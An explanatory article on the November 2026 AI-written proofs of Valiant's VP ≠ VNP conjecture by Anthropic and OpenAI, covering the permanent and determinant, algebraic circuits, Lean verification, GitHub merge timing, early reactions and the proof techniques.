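# The same-day proofs of VP ≠ VNP by Anthropic and OpenAI, November 2026

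## The conjecture and the way AI laboratories publish proofs

On 23 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1979, and its rival OpenAI published another a few hours later. AI models wrote both proofs. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed the conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, in algebraic complexity theory, which studies how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a polynomial. Roughly, he guessed that one polynomial, the permanent of a matrix, can't be computed quickly with these operations, although the determinant, which differs from it only in some minus signs, can. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called Anthropic's proof "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

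Both companies posted their proofs on GitHub, a website that hosts code, and included versions written for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step.

### Determinant and permanent

Take a square table of numbers, a matrix. Pick one entry from each row without using any column twice, multiply the entries, and add up these products over every possible way of picking. The result is the permanent. The determinant consists of the same products, but half of them carry a minus sign. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d):

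determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a 3×3 matrix with rows (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, i) there are six ways to pick:

determinant = aei + bfg + cdh − ceg − bdi − afh

permanent = aei + bfg + cdh + ceg + bdi + afh

*What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) fills the 3×3 table with the numbers 1 to 9 in order. The products aei, bfg and cdh add up to 225, and so do ceg, bdi and afh, so the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450.

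For an n×n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is a(i, j), the general formula is

permanent = Σ a(1, σ(1)) · a(2, σ(2)) · … · a(n, σ(n))

where σ runs over all n! orderings of the columns. The determinant multiplies each product by +1 or −1, depending on whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to produce the ordering σ.

The minus signs make the determinant easy to compute. If two rows of a matrix are equal, the products cancel in pairs and the determinant is zero. It follows that adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged. Gaussian elimination uses this to turn all the entries below the diagonal into zeros, swapping rows where necessary and keeping track of the sign. Only the product of the diagonal entries is then left to compute. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has determinant 4 − 6 = −2. Subtracting three times the top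 row from the bottom row gives (1, 2) and (0, −2), and the determinant is still −2. The same step changes the permanent from 4 + 6 = 10 to −2. Elimination therefore doesn't work for the permanent, and nobody has found a replacement that is nearly as fast.

The best known methods do improve on adding up all n! products. Ryser's formula, for a 2×2 matrix, computes the permanent as

(a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd

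The product of the row sums contains every way of taking one entry per row, including the bad ones that use a column twice, and the subtractions remove the bad ones. For an n×n matrix the formula has one term for each set of columns, and there are 2ⁿ such sets. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) compares the rough amounts of work, leaving out constant factors:

| Method | 10×10 matrix | 20×20 matrix | 30×30 matrix |
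|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant, about n⁴ | 10,000 | 160,000 | 810,000 |
| Permanent by Ryser's formula, about n² · 2ⁿ | 100,000 | 420 million | 970 billion |
| Either one by adding up all n! products | 3.6 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | a 33-digit number |

The n⁴ figure for the determinant is for a method without division. Gaussian elimination is faster, but it requires division, and Valiant's model allows only addition and multiplication.

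### Algebraic circuits, VP and VNP

An algebraic circuit starts from variables and constants and builds a polynomial one addition or multiplication at a time. It can reuse intermediate results any number of times. Its size is the number of operations, so a circuit for ad + bc has size 3. Since the constant −1 is available, a circuit can subtract by multiplying by −1 and adding.

Complexity theory studies how circuit size grows, so it works with families of polynomials, one for each n, such as the n×n permanent. VP, where the V stands for Valiant, is the set of families whose number of variables, degree and circuit size all stay below some fixed power of n. The degree is bounded separately because a circuit can reach degree 2ⁿ in only n operations by repeated squaring. Berkowitz's division-free algorithm shows that the determinant is in VP.

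VNP contains the families one gets from VP by summing over all 0/1 values of some of the variables:

fₙ(x) = Σ gₙ(x, e), summed over all e in {0,1}ᵐ

Here the family gₙ lies in VP and m is at most a fixed power of n. Each single term is cheap, but there are 2ᵐ of them. One can write Ryser's formula in exactly this shape, which shows that the permanent is in VNP:

permanent = Σ (2e₁ − 1) · … · (2eₙ − 1) · R₁ · … · Rₙ, summed over all e in {0,1}ⁿ

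where Rᵢ = e₁·x(i, 1) + … + eₙ·x(i, n). The variable eⱼ switches column j on or off, Rᵢ is the sum of row i over the columns that are on, and the factors 2eⱼ − 1 supply the signs. A single term takes on the order of n² operations. The whole question of VP versus VNP is whether sums like this one always have some shortcut. As Yehudayoff (2018), in *Separating Monotone VP and VNP*, puts it, can a sum over 0s and 1s significantly reduce circuit size?

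Every family in VP is also in VNP, because the sum in the definition of VNP can be over no variables. Valiant conjectured that the converse is false. He also proved that the permanent is complete for VNP, which means that every family in VNP is the permanent of some matrix, only polynomially larger, whose entries are variables and constants. Small circuits for the permanent would therefore yield small circuits for everything in VNP, so proving VP ≠ VNP comes down to proving that the size of circuits for the permanent must grow faster than every fixed power of n. Both November papers prove a superpolynomial lower bound of this kind.

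Valiant's theorem that the permanent is complete for VNP holds over every field (a number system with the four usual operations), including the real numbers, except those of characteristic 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0. The smallest such field contains only 0 and 1. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that addition and subtraction are the same in characteristic 2, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. The permanent therefore cannot be complete for VNP over such a field unless VP = VNP, and a proof that separates the two classes in characteristic 2 has to use a different polynomial.

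### What the conjecture says about P and NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps below some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems where a computer can check a "yes" in polynomial time when given evidence, such as a completed timetable that meets all the constraints. Whether P = NP is the central open question of the field. In Valiant's version, VP corresponds to P, VNP corresponds to NP, and the sum over 0s and 1s replaces the search for evidence.

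The analogy between VP ≠ VNP and P ≠ NP is looser than the names suggest. For a matrix of 0s and 1s, the permanent counts the ways to give each row a column of its own in which it has a 1. Valiant proved that computing it is as hard as any problem in #P, the class of problems that count the solutions of an NP problem. The true counterpart of VP ≠ VNP in ordinary computation is therefore the statement, which Fortnow gives in Computational Complexity, that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with polynomial size and a depth of order (log n)² cannot compute all the functions in #P. Depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, and the statement limits it because one can rearrange any VP circuit to have about that depth. Proving this statement would be a major separation of complexity classes, but a weaker result than proving that some NP problems have no polynomial-size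 circuits.

VP ≠ VNP does not imply even that weaker statement, let alone P ≠ NP. An algebraic circuit must compute the right polynomial for all input numbers, and it cannot access their binary digits. A program for 0/1 matrices only has to be correct on 0s and 1s, and it can manipulate the bits in any way. Proving that no small algebraic circuit exists therefore does not rule out a fast program.

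Fortnow gives an example of how different algebraic and Boolean circuits can be. One can test whether a VP circuit computes anything other than zero by evaluating it at random numbers, because a nonzero polynomial of moderate degree is rarely zero at a random point. The matching question for AND-OR circuits is whether any input makes the output true, which is NP-complete (as hard as anything in NP) even for circuits two layers deep.

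Conversely, a proof of P ≠ NP in its circuit form would also establish VP ≠ VNP, according to Naru News, though over some fields the argument needs a further conjecture. Complexity theorists have therefore thought of Valiant's problem as a "warmup", in Aaronson's word, because anyone trying to prove P ≠ NP through circuits could expect to solve it along the way.

### How far people had got

The lower bounds that mathematicians had proved by hand for unrestricted algebraic circuits were tiny. They date from Volker Strassen's work in 1973 and a paper by Walter Baur and Strassen in 1983. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) reports that in the forty years since then nobody had proved a bound for the m×m permanent of a higher order than m² log m. A circuit needs roughly m² operations just to use each of the matrix's m² entries once. For a 30×30 matrix, m² log m comes to a few thousand operations,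 while Ryser's formula takes about 970 billion, and nobody knew where between those two numbers the minimum lay.

Results were much stronger for monotone circuits, which work with non-negative numbers and never subtract. In 1982 Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved that monotone circuits for the permanent must have exponential size. Their argument depends on the lack of cancellation. Once a product of variables appears anywhere in the computation, it has to survive into the final answer, so a circuit cannot build up products quickly without also creating wrong ones that it cannot remove. The argument does not carry over to circuits that can subtract. The determinant, for example, has small circuits because they can cancel terms. Valiant had shown in 1980 that a single negation can save an exponential amount of work.

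Even the monotone version of VP versus VNP stayed open for decades after that, because the permanent turned out to be no help with it. Jerrum and Snir's argument looks only at which products occur in a polynomial, and it works just as well against monotone VNP, so the permanent lies outside both monotone classes. Yehudayoff separated them with another polynomial:

P = 2⁻ⁿ · Σ R₁ · … · Rₙ, summed over all e in {0,1}ⁿ

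Apart from the factor in front, this is the formula for the permanent given above without the signs 2eⱼ − 1. Yehudayoff proved that monotone circuits for this polynomial need size at least 2^(cn/log n) for some constant c > 0. This settled the monotone question but brought no progress on circuits with subtraction.

The best-known plan for the general case was geometric complexity theory, which Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni set out in 2001. It starts by restating the problem without circuits, as the question of how large a determinant is needed to express a permanent. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), flipping the sign of b is enough, since the determinant then becomes ad + bc, which is the permanent of the original matrix. For a 3×3 matrix with rows (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, i), no choice of sign flips works. The products aei, bfg and cdh already have a plus sign in the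 determinant, so the flips must leave all three unchanged. Together they use each of the nine entries once, so the nine signs must multiply to +1. The products ceg, bdi and afh have a minus sign, so the flips must reverse all three. They also use each entry once, so the same nine signs would have to multiply to −1, which is a contradiction.

One therefore has to write the permanent as the determinant of a bigger matrix. The determinant is in VP, so if a matrix of polynomial size were enough, the permanent would be in VP too. VP ≠ VNP therefore implies that the size of the matrix must grow faster than any polynomial. Mulmuley and Sohoni hoped to prove this from the different symmetries of the two polynomials, using algebraic geometry and representation theory, and then to move on to P versus NP. Neither of the November 2026 proofs uses their approach. AI had already made some progress on the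 determinant question the month before. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on Fortnow's website to papers by an unreleased OpenAI model, lists "A cubic permanent–determinant lower bound". A cubic bound is still polynomial, so it left Valiant's conjecture open.

### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. Human authors leave out steps their readers will find obvious, but a Lean proof has to include them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude needed 13 million lines to formalize that theorem and wrote them in 11 days. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) discusses a classic argument in complexity theory that is a single formula on paper. Formalizing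 it requires treating short inputs separately, because an inequality in it fails for small n, and proving that a trivial procedure runs in polynomial time on a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer. Formalizing VP and VNP does not require Turing machines, because their definitions mention only polynomials and circuits.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms that the file uses. The kernel does not check whether that statement is the theorem people had in mind, and the Lean manual warns that the check means something only if the two correspond. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false in Lean, where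 0 is a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A slip like Buzzard's is harmless, since no proof of a false statement will pass. Mistakenly writing down a true but easier statement would be worse. For instance, if a definition of "algebraic circuit" over the real numbers left out negative constants, then "the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits" would have a correct proof, but it would be the theorem Jerrum and Snir proved in 1982.

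A paper's Lean code does not always match the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. About 290 of the results had Lean code, and Buzzard counts around 38 of these where the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of those papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers a corollary. Later that month both companies announced that they had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain NP problems. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covered a weaker theorem than the company had announced, and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had compared its Lean proof with the printed one.

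Anyone with a large enough computer can do the rest of the checking mechanically. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* says to check that the code compiles, that the build includes the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. For proofs from a completely untrusted source, the Lean manual recommends a stricter tool called comparator. A person has to check only that the formal statement means what it should, but the amount of reading this takes varies enormously. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The definitions of VP and VNP take a few lines each on paper, so a reader should have far less to compare.

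### Commits, branches and merges

Both companies had used GitHub for earlier results, Anthropic for Fermat's Last Theorem in September and OpenAI for its 722 papers in October. Publishing this way is quick and doesn't require approval from an editor or referee. It also leaves a record of dates, which matters when two laboratories release the same theorem within hours.

A repository is a folder together with its history. Git, the program underneath GitHub, stores that history as a chain of commits. Each commit is a saved state of the files with an author, a short message, a date, and a pointer to the previous commit. Git takes the date from the clock on the author's computer, but the author can set a different one. The commit stays on that computer until someone uploads, or "pushes", it. A commit date can therefore be hours or weeks earlier than when anyone else could read the files, and on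 its own it is weak evidence of when a result existed.

Authors often prepare new material on a branch, a line of commits that runs alongside the main version, and then merge it into the main version. When they merge through GitHub's website, GitHub's servers record the time, so a merge time is harder to falsify than a commit date. The merge time may still differ from the time of publication. Anyone who finds a branch in a public repository can read it before the merge, and the owner of a private repository may merge first and make the repository public later, with the old dates intact. Some merges also combine a branch's commits into a single new one, which removes the earlier dates from the main version's history.

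Anthropic's paper was on a branch named "vp-vnp" before it was merged. Aaronson links to the copy on that branch, while Computational Complexity links to the main version. Both posts appeared the day after the release, but the Computational Complexity post came first, so the links don't show how long the paper was on the branch before the merge.

A company can announce a proof on social media hours after its files are up, or say nothing and let others find them. The reported date also depends on the reporter's time zone. Both merges happened on 23 November in the United States, when it was already the morning of 24 November in Beijing, and 新智元 gives the later date.

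## What was posted on 23 November 2026, and when

### The merge times

Anthropic merged its paper into the main version of its repository at 13:43 San Francisco time on Monday 23 November, and OpenAI did the same at 17:30, 3 hours and 47 minutes later. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported the times as 05:43 and 09:30 on 24 November, Beijing time.

Both releases fell on 23 November in US time and on 24 November in Chinese time. In UTC they fell on different dates, with Anthropic's merge at 21:43 on the 23rd and OpenAI's at 01:30 on the 24th. OpenAI used the American date in its paper's folder name, which ends in "November-23-2026".

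Other accounts support the date but don't give exact times. Aaronson, whose blog runs on US Central time, wrote on the 24th that Anthropic had released its proof "yesterday" and OpenAI "later the same day". This is correct in Central time, where the merges took place at 15:43 and 19:30. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, an article on a Pakistani technology site, says Anthropic posted its paper "late on November 23", which fits UTC better than Californian time. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, says the two publications were about four hours apart but gives neither time. That figure is probably the 3 hours and 47 minutes between the merges, rounded up.

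The gap of 3 hours and 47 minutes is the time between the two merges. People may have been able to read only one of the proofs for a longer or shorter time than that. If Anthropic's paper was already public on its "vp-vnp" branch before 21:43 UTC, the company's lead was longer, though OpenAI may also have
 had its files up early, which would reduce the lead. None of these accounts gives a time for the first upload to a branch or for an announcement by either company.

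With the first posts and articles added, the sequence looks like this:

| Event | UTC | US Pacific | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic merges its paper | 23 Nov, 21:43 | 23 Nov, 13:43 | 24 Nov, 05:43 |
| OpenAI merges its paper | 24 Nov, 01:30 | 23 Nov, 17:30 | 24 Nov, 09:30 |
| Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity | 24 Nov, 18:28 | 24 Nov, 10:28 | 25 Nov, 02:28 |
| Aaronson's post | 24 Nov, 23:17 | 24 Nov, 15:17 | 25 Nov, 07:17 |
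| Article by 新智元 | 25 Nov, 01:31 | 24 Nov, 17:31 | 25 Nov, 09:31 |
| Article by 张 on the website 科学网 | 26 Nov, 01:39 | 25 Nov, 17:39 | 26 Nov, 09:39 |

### What each company posted

Each release consists of a paper and Lean code. The details below come from 新智元, except the Anthropic paper's title, model, file count and human contribution, which come from Faisal. The OpenAI paper's title comes from its folder name.

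| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Title | VP ≠ VNP over every field | VP and VNP are different |
| Length of the paper | 70 pages | 30 pages |
| Author line | "CLAUDE · ANTHROPIC" | OpenAI |
| Model | an internal research model of Claude | an unnamed internal model |
| Lean code | about 73,000 lines in 324 files | about 440,000 lines |
| Human contribution, according to the company | researchers helped to improve the presentation | no statement in the early reports |

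Anthropic's title refers to the exception described earlier, that the permanent is easy to compute in characteristic 2. To cover every field, the paper also proves its bound for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. This polynomial keeps only the products in the permanent whose ordering runs through all the rows in a single loop. For the 3×3 matrix with entries a to i, it is bfg + cdh. The paper has more than a hundred references, the oldest a 1918 work by Hardy and Ramanujan. Its abstract states that the result does not settle P versus NP.

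According to Anthropic, its model discovered the result, wrote the paper and produced the Lean proof, and the company's researchers helped with the presentation. That help could have ranged from correcting typos to reorganizing all 70 pages. Anthropic's account, as Faisal relays it, also omits who picked the problem and how many attempts failed, and 新智元 reports that neither company disclosed how long its model had worked. The VP ≠ VNP paper names no human partner in the proof. For the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came out a week earlier, 新智元 reports that Claude worked with the mathematician Alpöge from 6 October to 16 November.

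OpenAI disclosed less. Its paper lists only the company as author, and it did not reveal whether the model belongs to the GPT series. Its October release also left out details. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that only ten of those proofs came with OpenAI's prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, while the rest came with neither. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell how much guidance a model received, and a person may have suggested a promising approach even if the paper lists no human author. The early reports on the November proofs mention no prompts from either company. OpenAI did add to its update log that it had obtained the result on 6 November.

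Anthropic's formalization has about 1,000 lines of Lean code per page of its paper, and OpenAI's has nearly 15,000 per page. According to 新智元, OpenAI's formalization still leaves out part of the paper. The paper also proves its bound for border circuits, which only have to approximate a polynomial arbitrarily well, but the Lean code covers only circuits that compute the polynomial exactly. Line counts are a poor guide to content because they depend on how compactly the code is written and how much it takes from existing libraries. Both formalizations are much shorter than the 13 million lines that Claude wrote for Fermat's Last Theorem.

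### Checks and corrections

Faisal reports two caveats from Anthropic's repository. No human mathematician had checked the proof, and only AI readers, not a mechanical check, had judged that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. 张 puts the first caveat slightly more weakly, saying that no mathematician had yet gone through the whole proof.

Anthropic set up a second checker, in addition to Lean, that rechecks the proof as part of the repository's automatic tests. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho, 2026), a reader's contribution to the Czech site Root.cz, reports that the proof has also passed an external check with three independently built verification programs. Extra checkers protect against a bug in Lean's kernel, because programs written by different people are unlikely to share the same mistake. They don't address Anthropic's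 second caveat, because they all start from the same formal statement.

That leaves people some reading to do, though they may not do it by working through 70 pages. On 5 November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, described how mathematicians had dealt with one of OpenAI's October results, a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros (hypothetical exceptions to the expected behavior of prime numbers) do not exist. Within weeks, several had posted simpler versions, most with the help of AI models, and the shortest took three pages. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who assembled one of these versions, told the magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI to explain the new ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. Rewriting a proof this way also checks the argument and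 gives other people something shorter to read.

A correction would be easier to find in OpenAI's repository than in Anthropic's. OpenAI keeps a history file for its mathematics papers. By 10 October, four days after the big release, Leech and colleagues had found three withdrawn proofs and fourteen repaired ones listed there, which they regard as normal for mathematics at the frontier. Anthropic presents its paper as a research artifact and does not maintain the repository or accept contributions to it, so readers have to report errors elsewhere. None of the accounts of the two VP ≠ VNP papers mentions a revision of either.

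### The first reactions

The early coverage was mostly about Anthropic. Faisal's article appeared on 24 November and does not mention OpenAI's proof. It was probably finished after OpenAI's merge, because the file name of its picture contains the time 09:02, which is later than the merge in both UTC and Pakistani time. Faisal noted the lack of human checking in the headline and concluded that the result would remain unconfirmed until independent mathematicians had examined both the argument and its formalization. This standard is stricter than necessary, since Lean has already checked the steps of the argument.

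Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity appeared nearly 17 hours after OpenAI's merge and also discusses only Anthropic's paper. Fortnow praised the result but wrote that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". He saw no route from the result to that problem, because it supplies no technique for dealing with the full power of ordinary computation.

Aaronson posted about five hours later, covering both proofs, and later added a link to Fortnow's post. He was less sure than Fortnow that P versus NP would stay out of reach. He wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP might follow the next day or in a year, and that nobody knew which. When Daniel Harlow asked whether the news had made him more confident that P ≠ NP is true, he answered that he had gone from 95% to 96%. He had been at 97% before the two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. 新智元 quotes him as saying,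 in an interview a few days before the release, that if he saw a proof that the permanent needs superpolynomially many operations, he would find it easier to believe that AI was about to settle P versus NP.

Aaronson was also impatient with doubts about the proofs because, in his view, the Lean code certifies them well beyond what a journal would normally require. He predicted that people would still declare them wrong because of some unused code or a small difference between the Lean and printed versions, and that such claims would go viral. He was willing to hear about real technical problems from experts. Seventeen minutes after the post went up, the mathematician Pace Nielsen commented that a website was already collecting money and AI agents for a joint search for a proof of P ≠ NP.

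miho reports that OpenAI published nine further papers on 24 November. One settles a question open since 1969 by showing that the number of steps needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows as n^2.25, compared with about n³ for the method taught in school. Another gives a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use to split signals into frequencies, and proves that no faster method exists in the standard model. Aaronson responded with a second post whose title is "HOLY SHIT" repeated four times. According to miho, he wrote there that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

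In China, 新智元 published its account on the morning of 25 November. It gave the merge times and compared the two companies at length to rival fleets that had broken through the outer wall of a fortress. The article by 张 followed a day later and relayed comments that researchers had given to New Scientist. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. He called it a powerful tool for studying why some computations are hard, but said that how widely it applies needs further study. Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford said that the classical P versus NP problem would still require new methods, which is close to Fortnow's view. A researcher at Imperial College London was more concerned with the long-term effects on science now that AI can do research in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

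## What the two proofs show and how they differ

### The two bounds

Both papers prove that the permanent of an n×n matrix needs algebraic circuits of superpolynomial size, but Aaronson notes that they arrive at different bounds:

Anthropic: size at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

OpenAI: size at least exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4)))

Ω((log n)^(4/3)) means a quantity that is at least c · (log n)^(4/3), for some fixed c > 0, once n is large enough. Faisal writes Anthropic's bound as n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), which is equivalent because (log n)^(4/3) is log n times (log n)^(1/3). This form makes it easier to see why the bound outgrows every polynomial. A polynomial such as n^10 has a fixed exponent, while the exponent here keeps growing with n, though extremely slowly. In the same form, OpenAI's bound is n^(c(log n)^(1/4)), whose exponent grows more slowly still.

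Suppose, for illustration, that both constants are 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. Anthropic's bound passes n^10 once (log n)^(1/3) exceeds 10, so once log n exceeds 1,000. OpenAI's bound passes it once log n exceeds 10,000. A matrix with log n = 1,000 has 2^1000 rows, a number with 302 digits. The next table writes the bounds, and the size of the best known circuits, as powers of n:

| log n | Anthropic's bound | OpenAI's bound | Best known circuits, about 2ⁿ |
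|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (n = 1,024) | n^2.15 | n^1.78 | n^102 |
| 20 (n about 1 million) | n^2.71 | n^2.11 | n^52,429 |
| 1,000 | n^10 | n^5.62 | n to a power with 299 digits |
| 10,000 | n^21.5 | n^10 | n to a power with 3,007 digits |

For n = 1,024, OpenAI's bound is below n², the number of entries in the matrix, so it gives no new information. Anthropic's bound overtakes the old n² log n bound only at a few thousand rows. The real constants could push all these thresholds much higher. If both constants were 1/10, Anthropic's bound would pass n^10 at log n = 1 million and OpenAI's at log n = 100 million. The theorems describe how the required computation grows in the long run, and they give almost no information about any matrix that would fit in a computer.

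Both bounds also leave a huge gap below 2ⁿ. Neither theorem rules out a circuit of size n^(log n), for example, which would be far smaller than the best known. This doesn't matter for Valiant's conjecture, which only requires a bound larger than every polynomial. Anthropic's bound is higher, so it implies OpenAI's wherever both apply.

### Why older methods stopped short

*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) gives the previous record for unrestricted circuits as order t log t, where t is the number of variables. This holds for explicit polynomials of polynomial degree over any field. The permanent has t = n² variables, so the record becomes the n² log n above.

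Strassen got this far by counting solutions of equations. The equations x₁^d = 1, …, x_t^d = 1 have d^t solutions in the complex numbers, because each variable can take d values. Each multiplication in a circuit can at most double the number of solutions, so computing all t powers takes at least t log d multiplications. Baur and Strassen extended this to single polynomials by showing that a circuit for a polynomial can be converted into one that computes all its partial derivatives and is larger by at most a constant factor. But if d is at most a fixed power of t, then log d is of order log t, and the method can't prove a lower bound above order t log t.

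Rank arguments are another standard tool, and Anthropic's proof contains one. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows one can choose so that none is a combination of the others. To define a rank for a polynomial, one splits its variables into two groups, x and y, and writes its coefficients in a matrix with a row for each product of x's and a column for each product of y's. A polynomial of the form p(x) · q(y) has a matrix of rank 1, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. The matrix for x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ has rank n, so writing this polynomial as a sum of products p(x) · q(y) requires at least n products.

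Some very easy polynomials also have high rank, however. Multiplying out

(x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂) … (xₙ + yₙ)

gives 2ⁿ products, each with its own row and its own column, so the rank is 2ⁿ. Yet a circuit computes the polynomial in 2n − 1 operations. High rank therefore proves difficulty only for circuits that have to work under some restriction.

Many earlier results have this weakness. *Depth Hierarchies for Symmetric Algebraic Circuits* (2026) points out that Ran Raz's 2004 superpolynomial bound for multilinear formulas applies to the determinant as much as to the permanent. A formula is a circuit that cannot reuse intermediate results, and in a multilinear one no variable is multiplied by itself. Bounds for circuits with a fixed number of multiplication layers have a similar problem. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) describes how Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas proved a superpolynomial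 bound for multiplying a long string of matrices with such circuits, and how Forbes extended it to every field. This matrix product can be written as a permanent that is only polynomially larger, so the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth either. But the matrix product is in VP, so the proof of its bound must rely on the depth restriction and does not apply to circuits without it.

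Researchers separated the permanent from the determinant for symmetric circuits, whose wiring looks the same after one reorders the rows and columns of the matrix. Unrestricted circuits need not have this symmetry.

Polynomial lower bounds for the permanent had meanwhile slowly improved in weaker models. *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, a paper on Anthropic's website, proves that formulas over fields of characteristic zero, such as the real numbers, need size of order n⁴/log n. The proof divides the n² entries into about n²/log n blocks of about log n entries each, and shows that a formula must use the entries of each block at least on the order of n² times. The bound for each block comes from the number of algebraically independent polynomials the block produces, which can't exceed n² because there are only n² variables. Even with a separate block for every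 entry, the method couldn't prove a bound above n⁴.

### The asymptotic spectrum and Anthropic's two cases

Strassen developed the asymptotic spectrum in the 1980s to study matrix multiplication. In 1969 he had shown how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. The method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so applying it recursively k times multiplies two 2^k × 2^k matrices with 7^k multiplications instead of 8^k. For k = 10 that is about 282 million instead of 1.07 billion. The work needed to do a task once is therefore a poor guide to the work needed to do it at scale, and Strassen wanted to know when many copies of one task, B, are enough to perform about as many copies of another task, A.

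Strassen's answer uses functions that assign each task a number. The numbers of two tasks add when the tasks are placed side by side and multiply when they are nested, as in the matrix trick. If one task can be obtained from another, its number is never larger than the other's. The task of doing n separate multiplications of two numbers gets the number n. The asymptotic spectrum is the set of all functions that follow these rules. Strassen proved that B is enough for A at scale exactly when no function in the spectrum gives A a larger number than B.

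For ordinary matrices, the only such function is the rank. Matrix multiplication corresponds to a three-dimensional table of numbers, and for such tables the spectrum contains several functions. Three of them are the ranks of the matrices formed by slicing the table along each of its three directions and laying the slices side by side.

By the theorem, either B is enough for A, or some function in the spectrum shows that it isn't. According to Fortnow's post on the Computational Complexity blog, Anthropic's proof uses a variant of the spectrum to split the problem into two cases, and settles one with a rank argument and the other with diagonalization. The proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry.

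A proof of this type doesn't have to establish which case is true. A textbook example is the proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, that proves the claim. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational.

The split into cases may explain how rank can be useful against unrestricted circuits even though rank alone doesn't distinguish easy polynomials from hard ones. Within its case, the rank argument can rely on an assumption that would be false in general. Fortnow's one-sentence summary leaves out what that assumption is and how the variant differs from Strassen's original.

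### Compression and diagonalization

Diagonalization goes back to Georg Cantor, who used it in 1891 to prove that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any list, one builds a new sequence that differs from the first one in the first digit, from the second one in the second digit, and so on. If the list starts with

0110…

1110…

1001…

then the new sequence starts with 101, and it cannot appear anywhere on the list.

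Here the list consists of everything that small circuits compute. A given number of operations can be wired up in only finitely many ways, but over the real numbers the constants can take infinitely many values. Counting dimensions solves this problem. A circuit with fixed wiring and three adjustable constants can compute at most a three-dimensional family of polynomials, while the polynomials a + bx + cx² + dx³ form a four-dimensional space. So the circuit can't compute most of them, and neither can any finite collection of such circuits.

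The same count shows that nearly all polynomials are hard for small circuits. To prove VP ≠ VNP one needs a hard polynomial inside VNP, and that is much more difficult, because finding something that isn't on the list normally means going through the list. This takes far more work than the definition of VNP allows. Complexity theorists often deal with this by assuming the opposite of what they want to prove and putting the assumption to work. For Valiant's conjecture, such an argument would go roughly like this:

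1. Suppose that the permanent has small circuits.
2. The permanent is complete for VNP, so everything in VNP then has small circuits.
3. Use these circuits to shorten other computations, until the list one has to avoid is short enough to handle within VNP.
4. Define a polynomial in VNP that differs from everything on the list.
5. By step 2 this polynomial has small circuits and belongs on the list, which is a contradiction.

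Aaronson's description of the two papers fits steps 3 and 4. He writes that both carry out a "highly nontrivial" compression and finish with a diagonalization. He does not say what they compress or how. The compression presumably takes up most of the papers' 70 and 30 pages. Either paper may depart from the general pattern outlined above.

The assumption in step 1, that the permanent is easy, is very powerful, and the more it makes possible, the more room there is for shortening in step 3. Fortnow mentions Seinosuke Toda's theorem that, in ordinary computation, the whole polynomial-time hierarchy reduces to the permanent. The hierarchy is a series of classes that starts with P and NP. Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all", as in the question whether a player has a first move that wins against every reply.

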